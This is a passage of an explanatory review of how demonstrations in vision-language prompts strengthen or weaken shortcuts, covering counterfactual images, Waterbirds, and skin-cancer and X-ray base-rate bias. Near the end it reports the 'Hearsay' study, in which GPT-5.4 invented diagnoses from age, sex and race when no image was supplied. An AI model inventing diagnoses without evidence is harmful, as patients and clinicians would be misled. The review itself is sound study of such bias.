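Each prompt had between 0 and 32 demonstrations. Wang and colleagues balanced the answers in each prompt and, where possible, used equal numbers of ordinary and counterfactual images. They drew ten sets of demonstrations for each task and number of demonstrations, and used the same sets for every query.

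Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest model in the test, made its 27.2-point gain on counterfactual images with 16 demonstrations, and gained only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, both kinds of image should have benefited. Two models with about 30 billion parameters show the same pattern. These are their accuracies over all five tasks, in percent:

| Model | Images | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
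|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Ordinary | 86.9 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Counterfactual | 60.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | Ordinary | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| Gemma-4 31B | Counterfactual | 67.1 | 86.1 |

The gap between the two kinds of image shrank from 26 to 9 points for Qwen3-VL and from 21 to about 1 for Gemma-4. Neither model lost much accuracy on ordinary images. The larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations.

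The sizes of these gains are uncertain because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports an overall gain of 9.7 points for Qwen3-VL 32B, but the gains on the two kinds of image, weighted by their shares of the benchmark, imply 5.7 points. It also gives that model's gain on counterfactual colours as 15.3 points in one place and 26.7 in another. In every version, the gain is much larger on counterfactual images.

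One of the five tasks is weaker evidence than the others. In that task, ordinary objects face forward, backward, left or right, while the counterfactual ones always face up or down. Demonstrations that include "up" and "down" might help only by showing that these answers are possible.

Small models gained little, and some got worse. Qwen3-VL 8B lost 11.5 points on counterfactual images in the direction task. Qwen3.5 4B, from a newer family, fell from 64.2% to 22.3% on the whole direction task and from 95.0% to 23.3% at counting circles, for which it had no misleading prior. Wang and colleagues suggest that contexts of more than 100,000 tokens may have been too long for some models, but this is hard to reconcile with the 256 tokens per image they give for Qwen3-VL. At that rate, the images in 32 demonstrations and a query would need fewer than 9,000 tokens. Whatever the cause, a longer prompt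 can lower a small model's accuracy on every group, whether or not a shortcut is involved.

### What the demonstrations changed

To find out how the demonstrations helped, Wang and colleagues divided the parts of each query image into prior cues and grounding cues. Prior cues were those the model's internal representation linked to the usual answer, such as the peacock's identity. Grounding cues showed the right answer, such as the visible legs. With 16 demonstrations, all four models they examined attended less to prior cues and more to grounding cues when answering.

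Attention alone does not explain the gains. Qwen3-VL 4B reduced its attention to prior cues more than the 32B model did, but its accuracy improved much less. Its attention to grounding cues rose only half as much as the 32B model's, so increasing attention to the legs may matter more than reducing attention to the peacock.

A second experiment tested whether the prior cues caused errors. When Wang and colleagues hid these cues from Qwen3-VL 32B and gave it no demonstrations, its accuracy at counting legs rose from 32.1% to 46.3%. Hiding the same number of other image parts, chosen at random, lowered it to 28.2%. Sixteen demonstrations raised accuracy more than hiding the cues did, to 54.4%.

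The content of the demonstrations clearly mattered to the larger models:

- Blank images in place of the demonstration pictures brought accuracy below the zero-shot score on all three tasks tested.
- Shuffled labels on a set of simple pictures lowered Qwen3-VL 235B from 81.1% with no demonstrations to 57.5% with 32. The 2B model barely changed (63.7% to 63.4%), which suggests that it was mostly ignoring which label went with which picture.
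- Demonstrations that counted plain shapes instead of animal legs raised the 32B model's leg-counting accuracy from 32.1% to 43.5%.

Demonstrations with plain shapes produced about half of the full improvement, which complicates the two-rule argument because they contained no animals and so no counterexamples to the model's prior about legs. Part of the effect may come from showing that the task is to count what is in the picture. Standard demonstrations also helped when the prompt stated the prior outright. When each leg-counting query began with a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs", 16 of them still brought accuracy to 51.0%, close to the 53.7% without the sentence.

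Demonstrations helped less where the model was bad at the task itself. Gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for animals with fewer. For pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where prior knowledge doesn't suggest an answer, demonstrations raised accuracy for some shape counts and lowered it for others. A model can stop relying on the shortcut and still get the answer wrong. Even with 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 32B counted the legs correctly on only 35.8% of counterfactual animals, up from 4.2%, while Gemma-4 improved from 21.3% to 70.1%.

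Unlike in the basic test of shortcut copying, the model in these experiments learned the shortcut in training, so the demonstrations did not have to undo a correlation they had introduced. The prompts also contained more counterexamples. A balanced prompt with 16 demonstrations has about eight counterexamples, and a random prompt from a pool with 10% minority examples would need about 80 demonstrations to have as many. The results show that many counterexamples can weaken a strong prior, but not that lengthening a skewed prompt has the same effect.

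### From two examples to two thousand

An earlier test with far fewer demonstrations gave much less promising results. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked models to count the legs of animals with one leg too many. The few-shot prompt contained one normal animal and one with an extra leg, both correctly labelled. They also tried adding that the labels "had been verified", and then a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. They tested two OpenAI models from 2025, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering. The table shows how often each model gave the correct number of legs and how often it gave the animal's usual number.

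| Prompt | o4-mini: right | o4-mini: usual number | GPT-4.1: right | GPT-4.1: usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.18% | 97.25% | 9.52% | 79.67% |
| Two demonstrations | 1.84% | 80.51% | 25.27% | 70.70% |
| With verified labels | 2.57% | 77.94% | 23.81% | 72.53% |
| With verified labels and a hint | 8.30% | 13.04% | 60.81% | 30.40% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy more than doubled after a single counterexample, although the main text of the paper concludes that such demonstrations do not help. That conclusion is fair for o4-mini, which seems to have treated the five-legged animal as a labelling error. Some of its answers included doubts about whether the labels were right. Under the two-rule argument, a counterexample treated as a labelling error provides almost no evidence.

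With the hint, o4-mini nearly stopped giving the usual number, but about 79% of its answers were a different wrong number. The prior had masked a weakness at counting, much as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. They attribute the poor few-shot results to too few demonstrations with too little variety in their answers. Their results support that explanation, although they used different models and images.

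In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to about 2,000 demonstrations of classifying the sentiment of financial news. In one version they rotated the labels, so that "negative" became "neutral", "neutral" became "positive" and "positive" became "negative". With few demonstrations, accuracy was much lower than with ordinary labels, but it approached the ordinary level as the number of demonstrations grew. The same happened when they replaced the labels with the letters A, B and C.

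With rotated labels, the model's confidence in its answers instead fell at first and then rose steeply, as one would expect if the demonstrations had to weaken the labels' old meanings before the model could adopt the new ones. Krishna Kumar's test with flipped labels, in which eight demonstrations moved a small model about halfway, is consistent with an early stage of this process.

Every demonstration in the rotated prompts contradicted the prior, which is even more favourable to recovery than the half-and-half mixture that Wang and colleagues used. In a skewed prompt, most demonstrations agree with the shortcut. With a 10% minority share, 2,000 demonstrations would include only about 200 counterexamples. Under Bayes' rule, those 200 would be overwhelming evidence against the shortcut, but they would not outweigh the other demonstrations in a model that simply follows the majority of similar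 examples.

Another experiment in the same paper makes that possibility plausible. When Agarwal and colleagues gave Gemini lists of numbers to classify, its accuracy closely tracked that of a nearest-neighbour method, which gives each query the majority label of the five most similar examples. In such a method, a counterexample to the background rule affects only queries that resemble it. If the background dominates the measure of similarity, a waterbird on land will have mostly landbirds on land as its neighbours. A longer context adds more examples of both without changing their ratio. If the model classifies images in a similar way, its recovery would depend on whether similarity is based mainly on the bird or the background.

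More demonstrations did not always help Gemini, even on tasks with no planted shortcut:

- On competition mathematics problems with human-written solutions, accuracy peaked at about 125 demonstrations and then declined.
- On a set of graduate-level science questions, it was lower with 250 demonstrations than with 125.
- In one test of summarising news articles, quality declined after 50 demonstrations, and some summaries contained invented dates and times.

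Agarwal and colleagues could not explain these declines. A drop in worst-group accuracy in a very long prompt may therefore come from a general decline in performance rather than a stronger shortcut. Accuracy on the majority groups helps separate the two, since a general decline should lower it too.

### Whether models look at the demonstration images

All of this assumes that models use their demonstrations, which may not be true of images. Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Watch and Learn* that vision-language models rely heavily on the surrounding text and make too little use of the images. If so, photographs of waterbirds on land would give the model only weak evidence, however many the prompt contained.

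They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on two tasks with hidden rules, one about clocks and the other about arithmetic with an unknown operation. It scored 99.8% when the demonstrations were written out as text. It did equally well when it first transcribed the pictures itself, so it could evidently read them. Given only the pictures, it scored 78.3% with an instruction that described the task and 44.8% with a generic instruction to look at the demonstrations. Most of that drop came from the clock task, where accuracy fell from 70.4% to 12.8%. In the arithmetic task, it fell from 86.1% to 76.7%.

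The model still used the images, though less than it could have. Across five tasks with the generic instruction, its accuracy rose from 66.6% with four demonstrations to 84.6% with 16. With four demonstrations, shuffling the answers lowered accuracy by 30.9 points and shuffling the images lowered it by 30.5. Removing the demonstrations altogether lowered it only slightly more, by 34.2 points, so the model was learning from the pairing of images and labels.

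The 8B model uses the demonstrations when nothing else in the prompt conveys the rule. The Qwen3-VL model that barely reacted to shuffled labels was smaller, with 2 billion parameters, and the question told it what to do, so it could answer without the demonstrations.

The wording of the question also helped the model in the leg-counting experiments, because it identified legs as the feature to look for. A prompt that asks whether a picture shows a waterbird gives similar help. If the prompt instead labels the same pictures "A" and "B", the model would have to work out from the images alone whether the letters refer to birds or scenery, and it will probably recover more slowly.

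Shabtay and colleagues also showed that training can reduce the problem. They built 23,578 synthetic exercises, each with one to five pictures whose labels follow a rule that the text never states. Fine-tuning three models on these exercises raised their average accuracy on 11 other tasks by 8.1 to 18.0 points. Stating the rule in the training prompts reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's gain on the five main tasks at four demonstrations from 22.0 points to 12.3. On those tasks, the fully trained 8B model averaged 76.2% over one, two and four demonstrations, about the same as Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 5 (76.1%), so frontier models also have room to improve at learning from pictures.

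A model that learns better from pictures can also be misled more by them. When Shabtay and colleagues gave the models four demonstrations of a rule that was wrong for the query, the original Qwen3-VL-8B lost 50.2 points and the trained version lost 78.6. The trained model would presumably make better use of an example of a waterbird on land, but if the prompt contained none, it might also learn more readily that water means waterbird.

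## Whether image backgrounds and patient groups carry over

The four views differ on whether shortcuts in natural images, such as an animal's surroundings or a patient's skin colour, carry over from the demonstrations as planted text triggers do. The copying view predicts that any feature correlated with the labels will carry over, while the prior-knowledge view predicts that a model that can already recognise dogs will ignore the background. The views also differ on what happens beyond a few dozen examples, in contexts of hundreds like those Harutyunyan and colleagues used. They leave open whether the choice of examples changes the result more than the number does.

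### Test images that reverse the pairing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4V and an early Gemini Pro, two vision-language models from late 2023. From each dataset they took two categories and two domains (styles or sources of image). The demonstrations showed each category in only one domain, and the test images swapped the pairings. For example, if the demonstrations showed sketched dogs and photographed horses, the test images would show photographed dogs and sketched horses.

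The domain therefore perfectly predicted the label in every context, and every query came from a minority group. A model that relied only on the domain would score 0%, and one that guessed would score about 50%.

Three of their datasets contain everyday images. Coloured MNIST has handwritten digits in red or blue, and DomainNet has objects in styles such as sketches, paintings and photographs. iWildCam has animals photographed by camera traps around the world. It is the closest of the three to Waterbirds, because each camera trap has its own scenery. These are the accuracies on the reversed test images, in percent:

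| Model | Demonstrations | Coloured digits | DomainNet | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0 | 89.6 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4V | 2 | 49.0 | 73.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4V | 4 | 78.4 | 93.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4V | 8 | 80.3 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 46.9 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| Gemini | 2 | 64.1 | 91.9 | 78.6 |
| Gemini | 4 | 56.3 | 94.0 | 85.4 |
| Gemini | 8 | 58.3 | 86.0 | 93.6 |

GPT-4V lost 40.6 points on the digits with two demonstrations but regained most of them with eight. On DomainNet, it first lost 12 points but ended 12 points above its zero-shot score. Gemini dipped and recovered on iWildCam, held steady on DomainNet before dropping at eight demonstrations, and did better on the digits with demonstrations than without.

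Zhang and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations in the demonstrations are a substantial threat, citing GPT-4V's drops on the digits and DomainNet. This fits the two-shot results, but with eight demonstrations, four of the six scores are higher than with none.

No score fell much below 50% either, whereas GPT2-large fell to 22.0% with Tang and colleagues' trigger word. GPT-4V may have scored 49.0% on the digits because it followed the colour on a little under half of the images, or because it became confused and guessed. Majority-group scores would have distinguished the two, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

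An image background probably influences a model less than a repeated sentence does. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) studied seven models writing captions and found that they attended mainly to the text of their demonstrations and made little use of the images. Models also need little help recognizing ordinary objects. In *FewMMBench* (2026), the stronger open models recognized more than 85% of objects with no demonstrations, and adding four or eight made little difference, so these models probably wouldn't learn much of a shortcut from the demonstrations either.

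### What confounded demonstrations fail to teach

Other experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that confounded demonstrations did harm that was harder to see. The researchers also gave the models demonstrations from the same distribution as the test images, and demonstrations from a different domain but without the reversed pairing. The table shows the change in GPT-4V's accuracy, in percentage points, from zero to eight demonstrations. HAM10000 is a collection of skin-lesion images.

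| Demonstrations | iWildCam | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the test images | +36.6 | +20.3 |
| Different domain | +28.8 | +13.9 |
| Pairing reversed in the test | +8.0 | +2.0 |

GPT-4V learned most of what it could about skin lesions from examples in an unfamiliar domain, but almost nothing from confounded examples. A prompt can therefore lead to poor accuracy on minority groups even if the model doesn't adopt the shortcut.

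The comparison is rough because the test images differed between experiments. On iWildCam, GPT-4V's zero-shot score was 63.4% in the same-distribution test and 80.0% in the reversed test, so it had less room to improve in the reversed test. This difference in room to improve can't explain the result for skin lesions, where the zero-shot score was slightly lower in the reversed test (49.0% against 53.9%).

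### Recovery without counterexamples

GPT-4V's initial drop in accuracy on the digits and its later recovery are both hard to explain if the model simply weighs evidence. By the two-rule argument, eight demonstrations without a counterexample should have left its accuracy flat. And if the first two demonstrations did lead the model to use colour, six more with the same pairing should hardly have made it stop.

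Meaningful label names may partly explain why GPT-4V did well on DomainNet in the end, but not why it first got worse. The prompts listed the possible labels before each answer, and a choice between "dog" and "horse" makes it fairly clear that the question is about the animal and not the drawing style.

Meaningful names can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Allen and colleagues tested mostly went by shape in photographs even though made-up names such as "dax" gave no hint. In another experiment, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, giving three examples that shared a shape but varied in colour seemed to make the model apply the name by shape more often. This is roughly the effect that counterexamples to colour should have, but the results were very noisy.

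Another possibility is that the demonstrations affected the format of the answers. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, found that the accuracy of OpenFlamingo, an older open model, rose steadily with demonstrations from the test dataset but barely rose with demonstrations from another dataset for the same kind of task. The scoring marked some of its correct answers wrong because they had two words instead of one. The researchers suspect that the model learned little from its demonstrations except the format.

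Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations contained only an answer, while the query asked for an answer, a confidence score and a reason. This mismatch might have affected their results. Huang and colleagues tested a similar mismatch in LLaVA-CoT, a model trained to reason before it answers. When its demonstrations contained only answers, its accuracy on science questions fell from 91.5% with one demonstration to 84.8% with eight. When they also contained reasoning in the expected format, it fell only from 92.8% to 90.5%.

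So a format mismatch could cause a drop, but in that test the drop grew with the number of demonstrations, whereas GPT-4V recovered. GPT-4V also scored 89.6% with no demonstrations, so it could already produce answers in the required format.

Demonstrations can also lower a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to format or shortcuts. In Rostami (2026), *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy at sorting small photographs into four categories fell from 94% with no demonstrations to 38% with 64 correctly labelled ones, though its answers were still valid labels. Most of the models tested were small and open, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost accuracy. Some models kept their accuracy as the prompt grew but still couldn't learn a new rule from the demonstrations, so Rostami found that tolerating more demonstrations and learning from them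 are separate abilities.

In *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini a single random example with no planted correlation, and its accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.2 points on three medical datasets. Zhang and colleagues ran no group-balanced control on the digits, so GPT-4V's drop in accuracy there may not have come from the colours.

A model can also find the right rule but give the wrong answer. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) asked models to find the one object in a picture that differed from the rest in shape or colour. One model correctly looked for an unusual shape but named the square instead of the star, because it attended to the wrong part of the picture. Counting wrong answers alone would not distinguish this mistake from a shortcut.

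Some of the pattern is probably noise. The results have no error bars, and all of GPT-4V's scores on DomainNet and iWildCam are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 test images. A score of 80% would then have a standard error of 4 points, so the small ups and downs on iWildCam mean little. A drop of 40 points is far too large to be sampling error.

The selection of images seems to matter more. Another part of the same paper tested models on coloured digits with no demonstrations. GPT-4V scored 64.6% and Gemini scored 72.9%. In the reversed test, also without demonstrations, GPT-4V scored 25 points higher and Gemini scored 26 points lower.

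The order of the demonstrations also affects accuracy. In *SMMILE* (2025), a set of medical problems written by experts, accuracy was up to 47 points lower when the example that shared the query's answer came first in the prompt rather than later. A single run with two demonstrations tests only one of the two possible orders, so its result could easily be unrepresentative.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the data can't distinguish between them. The experiment does give some evidence against the strong form of the copying view, since two capable models were given eight demonstrations that fitted the shortcut perfectly and still classified most of the reversed everyday images correctly.

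### Base rates for patient groups

Medical images are a harder case because the core feature is often difficult to see. Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on two diagnoses:

- Skin cancer: photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be benign or malignant, from patients with light or dark skin. The test set had 104 images, split evenly between the two, and a quarter of the lesions in each group were malignant.
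- Pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung: chest X-rays of men and women. The test set had 100 patients, split evenly by sex, and half of each group had the condition.

They first confirmed that models give a diagnosis more often when it is more common in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues had seen related effects when they varied the proportions of two labels among eight demonstrations, which lowered Gemini's accuracy by up to 13.1 points.

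Xu and colleagues then kept the number of demonstrations fixed and changed how common the diagnosis was within each patient group. For example, the prompt might contain many malignant lesions on dark skin and few on light skin. They measured:

prediction gap = (share of one group that the model diagnoses with the condition) − (share of the other group)

The groups had equal true rates in the test set, so a perfect model would have no gap whatever the prompt contained. For most combinations of model and dataset, the gap followed the difference between the groups in the prompt. It reached about 30 points on skin images and about 10 on X-rays.

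Using a group's base rate can be good reasoning, unlike following a trigger sentence. Suppose a lesion's appearance is twice as likely if the lesion is malignant as if it is benign. If a quarter of lesions are malignant, the probability of cancer is 40%, and "benign" is the better guess. If the malignancy rates in the prompt are instead 45% on dark skin and 5% on light skin, the same appearance implies a probability of 62% on dark skin and 10% on light skin. The model should then give different answers for two patients with identical lesions, but only if the rates in the prompt are true of the patients it will see, which they were not here.

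The calculation also suggests why patient groups carried over more clearly than drawing styles. The animal in a photograph of a dog is easy to identify, so the style adds almost nothing, but when a lesion is ambiguous, the skin around it appears to carry information. The lesion case is more like the hospital equipment than Waterbirds, and a longer prompt with the same skew would only make the misleading rates look more certain. Xu and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations fixed in this experiment, so they did not test that.

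The prediction gap doesn't measure worst-group accuracy, because a gap of 30 points could come from missed cancers in one group, false alarms in the other, or both. If the share of light-skinned patients diagnosed with cancer fell by 15 percentage points, and every changed diagnosis was a missed cancer, the model would miss 60% of the cancers in that group. If every change instead corrected a false alarm, accuracy would improve. Distinguishing these cases would require the accuracy for each of the four groups formed by skin type and diagnosis.

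### Whether the model can see the group

A model can use a group's base rate only if it can tell which patients belong to the group. Xu and colleagues propose that this explains the difference between the two datasets. The models classified skin type very accurately with no demonstrations. They identified a patient's sex from a chest X-ray better than chance but much less accurately than skin type, even though the researchers gave them up to 50 demonstrations and reported each model's best result. If they are right, the effect will grow as models get better at recognizing groups.

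This account is plausible, but two datasets can't establish it, especially since they also differ in the condition being diagnosed, the share of patients who have it, and probably how hard it is to see. One result also counts against it. A reviewer noticed that GPT-4o was better than the other models at identifying sex from X-rays, but its diagnoses depended less on sex. Xu and colleagues suggested in their reply that safety training may discourage GPT-4o from using a patient's sex in a diagnosis. If so, recognizing a patient's group and using it in a diagnosis are separate steps, and training could affect either.

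Safety training may also have limited the evidence. Claude declined to answer so often on the X-rays that Xu and colleagues left it out of some experiments. All three models refused to guess a patient's race from an X-ray, but this doesn't show that they were unable to detect it. Older specialised networks could identify race from X-rays very accurately.

The samples were small, with only about a dozen malignant test images in each skin group, so missing one more cancer lowered the share detected by about 8 percentage points. Xu and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported that most, but not all, of the effects were statistically significant. They also pointed out, reasonably, that the choice of test images affects average predictions less than it affects accuracy.

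### Balanced prompts as the number of shots rose

If a model learns a bias from unequal base rates, equal rates might remove it. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving both groups in the prompt the same share of positive diagnoses as the test set, then adding demonstrations.

On skin images, GPT-4o had almost no prediction gap without demonstrations, but as the balanced prompt grew, it began to diagnose cancer about 10 points more often in patients with dark skin. Gemini started with a gap of about 20 points in the same direction, which shrank modestly. On X-rays, neither model had much of a gap at any number of demonstrations.

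GPT-4o's growing gap can't be a shortcut copied from the prompt, because the demonstrations contained no correlation between skin type and diagnosis. A further experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this. They measured GPT-4o's F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the cancers without raising many false alarms. As they added demonstrations, the score rose for patients with dark skin and fell for those with light skin, whether the demonstrations showed only dark skin, only light skin or equal numbers of both.

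Perhaps any set of example lesions made GPT-4o more likely to diagnose cancer, and this affected the two groups differently. Xu and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. The F1 scores depend heavily on the dozen or so malignant images in each group, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

This result shows a limit of balancing the examples. When Wang and colleagues balanced ordinary and counterfactual images, their demonstrations corrected a training prior because about half of them contradicted it. Equal cancer rates on light and dark skin are much weaker evidence, because they show that the rates don't differ but not how a cancer looks on each kind of skin.

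A tester who gave GPT-4o a long skewed prompt without a group-balanced control could also wrongly attribute about 10 points of the gap to the skew.

### Results since BiasICL

Several later studies measured group differences in medical prompts, but none described here varied the link between group and label as directly.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, studied which patients appear in the demonstrations when two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med, detect glaucoma in eye images. For each way of grouping the patients, they compared the imbalance in the demonstrations (the largest group's share minus the smallest group's) with the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. The two were correlated (R = 0.67), and Li and colleagues conclude that imbalance in the demonstrations causes the unfairness.

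Their figures for Qwen suggest another reading. All of these are in percentage points:

| | Gender | Race | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance among random demonstrations | 11.2 | 67.3 | 86.3 |
| Accuracy gap with eight random demonstrations | 4.1 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Accuracy gap with no demonstrations | 5.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 |

The gaps were in the same order without any demonstrations, so the demonstrations can't have created that order. A group that is rare in the prompt is probably rare in the test data too, which inflates the measured gap. Random demonstrations reduced all three gaps, although most of the patients they showed came from the largest racial and ethnic groups. A group also gives the model a shortcut only if the prompt links it to a diagnosis, and a group can be rare in the prompt without such a link.

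To reduce the gap, Li and colleagues balanced the demonstrations by both patient group and diagnosis. In their main results, the average gap was 5.75 points, only slightly smaller than the 6.08 points with random demonstrations. The method does better in their comparison of four and eight shots, but its eight-shot figures there are identical to a rival method's figures in the main results. That comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the number of examples affects the gap.

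A model's confidence can also be less reliable for some patient groups than for others, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Shen, Szeto and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, found this in a vision-language model given a few medical demonstrations. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident about a man, but only 70% of the time when it is equally confident about a woman.

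Shen and colleagues' prompts stated the group in words, so the model did not have to recognize it from the image. To estimate the bias, they kept the demonstrations but replaced the query with a question about "an arbitrary fundus of a male" (the fundus is the back of the eye) and attached no image. The model should then favour neither answer, so they treated any preference as bias and corrected for it. Jang and colleagues used a similar correction for text, but Shen and colleagues' correction is specific to each group. It could therefore counteract a base rate learned from a skewed prompt, but it would also remove a real difference between groups, because it assumes that the answers are equally likely in every group.

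The newest models still associate patient groups with particular diagnoses, even without demonstrations. *Hearsay* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for a diagnosis without supplying the image. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of image type, age, sex and race. When the missing image was a brain scan, it named multiple sclerosis for 77% of young women and a meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining, for 98% of older women. Claude refused in most cases and invented diagnoses for six combinations, while Gemini rarely invented one.

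Some of these associations reflect real differences in who gets which disease, and the models had no image to correct them. The results show that a tester can't assume a recent model starts out neutral between patient groups, though they don't show what these models would do with skewed demonstrations. GPT-5.4 already associates multiple sclerosis with women, so if most of the women in a prompt's demonstrations have the disease, a high rate of that diagnosis among women could come from the demonstrations or from the model's existing association.

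## Worst-group accuracy from four examples to hundreds

Finding out whether a longer prompt increases or reduces a model's reliance on a shortcut requires measuring worst-group accuracy on one task at many context sizes. Harutyunyan and colleagues did this for up to 512 demonstrations in a 2024 paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They trained small transformers for the purpose instead of testing off-the-shelf language models, so they knew everything the models had seen.

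DINOv2, a pretrained image model whose weights stayed fixed, turned each photograph into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Each demonstration gave the transformer one embedding and its label instead of the photograph itself. The main transformer had 80 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as a small open language model. Half of the demonstrations in each context were waterbirds, and 10% of each kind of bird came from its minority group, so a full context had about 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water.

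### Why the ordinary recipe gives a flat curve

Researchers usually train an in-context learner by putting labelled examples in a row and having the network predict each label from everything before it. One long sequence therefore trains the network at every context size. Harutyunyan and colleagues built two million such sequences from the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds.

The rule linking embeddings to labels was the same in all two million sequences, which led to the in-weights learning described in the first section. Worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with 4 demonstrations and 84.8% with 512. The model was barely using its prompt, so this nearly flat accuracy is not evidence that it resisted the skew in the prompt.

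The training recipe also doesn't discourage the shortcut. Every image the network labels in training comes from the same skewed pool as the demonstrations, so guessing from the background is right 90% of the time.

### Two changes to the training

Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the 768 positions of the embeddings to stop the network from storing the answer. Each training sequence had its own random order, applied to every image in it. A number that helped identify a gull might be in position 5 in one sequence and position 600 in the next, so the network had to infer from the demonstrations which positions mattered. An earlier attempt with 10,000 stored rotations of the embeddings failed because the network could still partly memorise the results.

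To discourage the shortcut, they changed which images the network had to label. After each demonstration they inserted an extra image, called an intermediate query, and trained the network only on its answers to these queries. All four groups were equally likely among the queries, while the demonstrations stayed skewed:

```
Ordinary:  image 1, label 1,          image 2, label 2,          image 3, ...
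Changed:   image 1, label 1, query 1, image 2, label 2, query 2, image 3, ...
```

The network could not use earlier queries, so each answer depended only on the current query and the demonstrations before it. A guess based on the background was now right only half the time at every context size.

Balancing the queries at every context length was important. When the researchers balanced only the last image in each sequence, the network did much better at the full context length but behaved much like the ordinary one at shorter lengths. Such a network would improve at the full length because training had penalised the shortcut only at that position, but its curve could be misread as recovery due to more demonstrations.

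The balanced queries require a record of each training image's background. The finished network does not need this information about the demonstrations it receives.

### The curves for Waterbirds

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the transformers with three conventional methods, applied afresh to the demonstrations in each context. Nearest neighbour gives a query the label of the single most similar demonstration. The other two train a classifier with ERM or GroupDRO. These are the worst-group accuracies on ordinary Waterbirds, in percent:

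| Demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipe | 87.0 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| Shuffling only | 70.9 | 75.3 | 80.7 | 83.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| Shuffling and balanced queries | 68.4 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.3 | 72.5 | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
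| ERM | 63.0 | 70.8 | 77.3 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| GroupDRO | 64.6 | 71.5 | 77.8 | 83.5 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.1 |

Every method that learned from the demonstrations improved with more of them. Shuffling alone was enough, although worst-group accuracy remained about 5 points below majority-group accuracy. Balanced queries gave no further improvement here. The figures are averages over five training runs, which typically differed by a point or two, so small differences between rows mean little.

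More examples did not always help the conventional methods. On the whole training set, ERM reached 84.2% and nearest neighbour 90.0%, both lower than with 512 demonstrations. The whole set has nearly five times as many minority images as a 512-demonstration context, but they make up only 5% of the whole set. Harutyunyan and colleagues write as if all three methods declined, but GroupDRO did slightly better on the whole set (92.4%).

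A shuffled transformer trained and tested on group-balanced contexts of 128 demonstrations, 32 from each group, reached 90.4%, only slightly more than the 89.9% with skewed contexts of the same length. The skew evidently did little harm on this dataset.

### A version with an obvious background

The researchers attribute this to DINOv2 representing the object in a photograph better than its surroundings. They checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read one feature from the embeddings. With 512 training examples, a probe identified the bird about 95% of the time and the background only about 65% of the time.

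They therefore made a harder dataset, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a fixed list of numbers to every embedding with one background and subtracting it from every embedding with the other. The added list was as large as an average embedding, measured as the length of a vector. A probe could then read the background perfectly. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent:

| Demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
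|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipe | 83.0 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| Shuffling only | 10.9 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 58.4 | 67.1 | 74.3 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| Shuffling and balanced queries | 61.9 | 68.2 | 75.9 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 27.9 | 45.0 | 52.6 | 61.7 | 71.2 |
| ERM | 6.8 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 35.3 | 29.5 | 45.8 | 65.4 | 75.7 |
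| GroupDRO | 7.4 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 65.1 | 78.6 | 86.9 |

Balanced queries now added 51 points at 4 demonstrations and 13 at 512. The transformer trained with both changes beat the conventional methods at every size.

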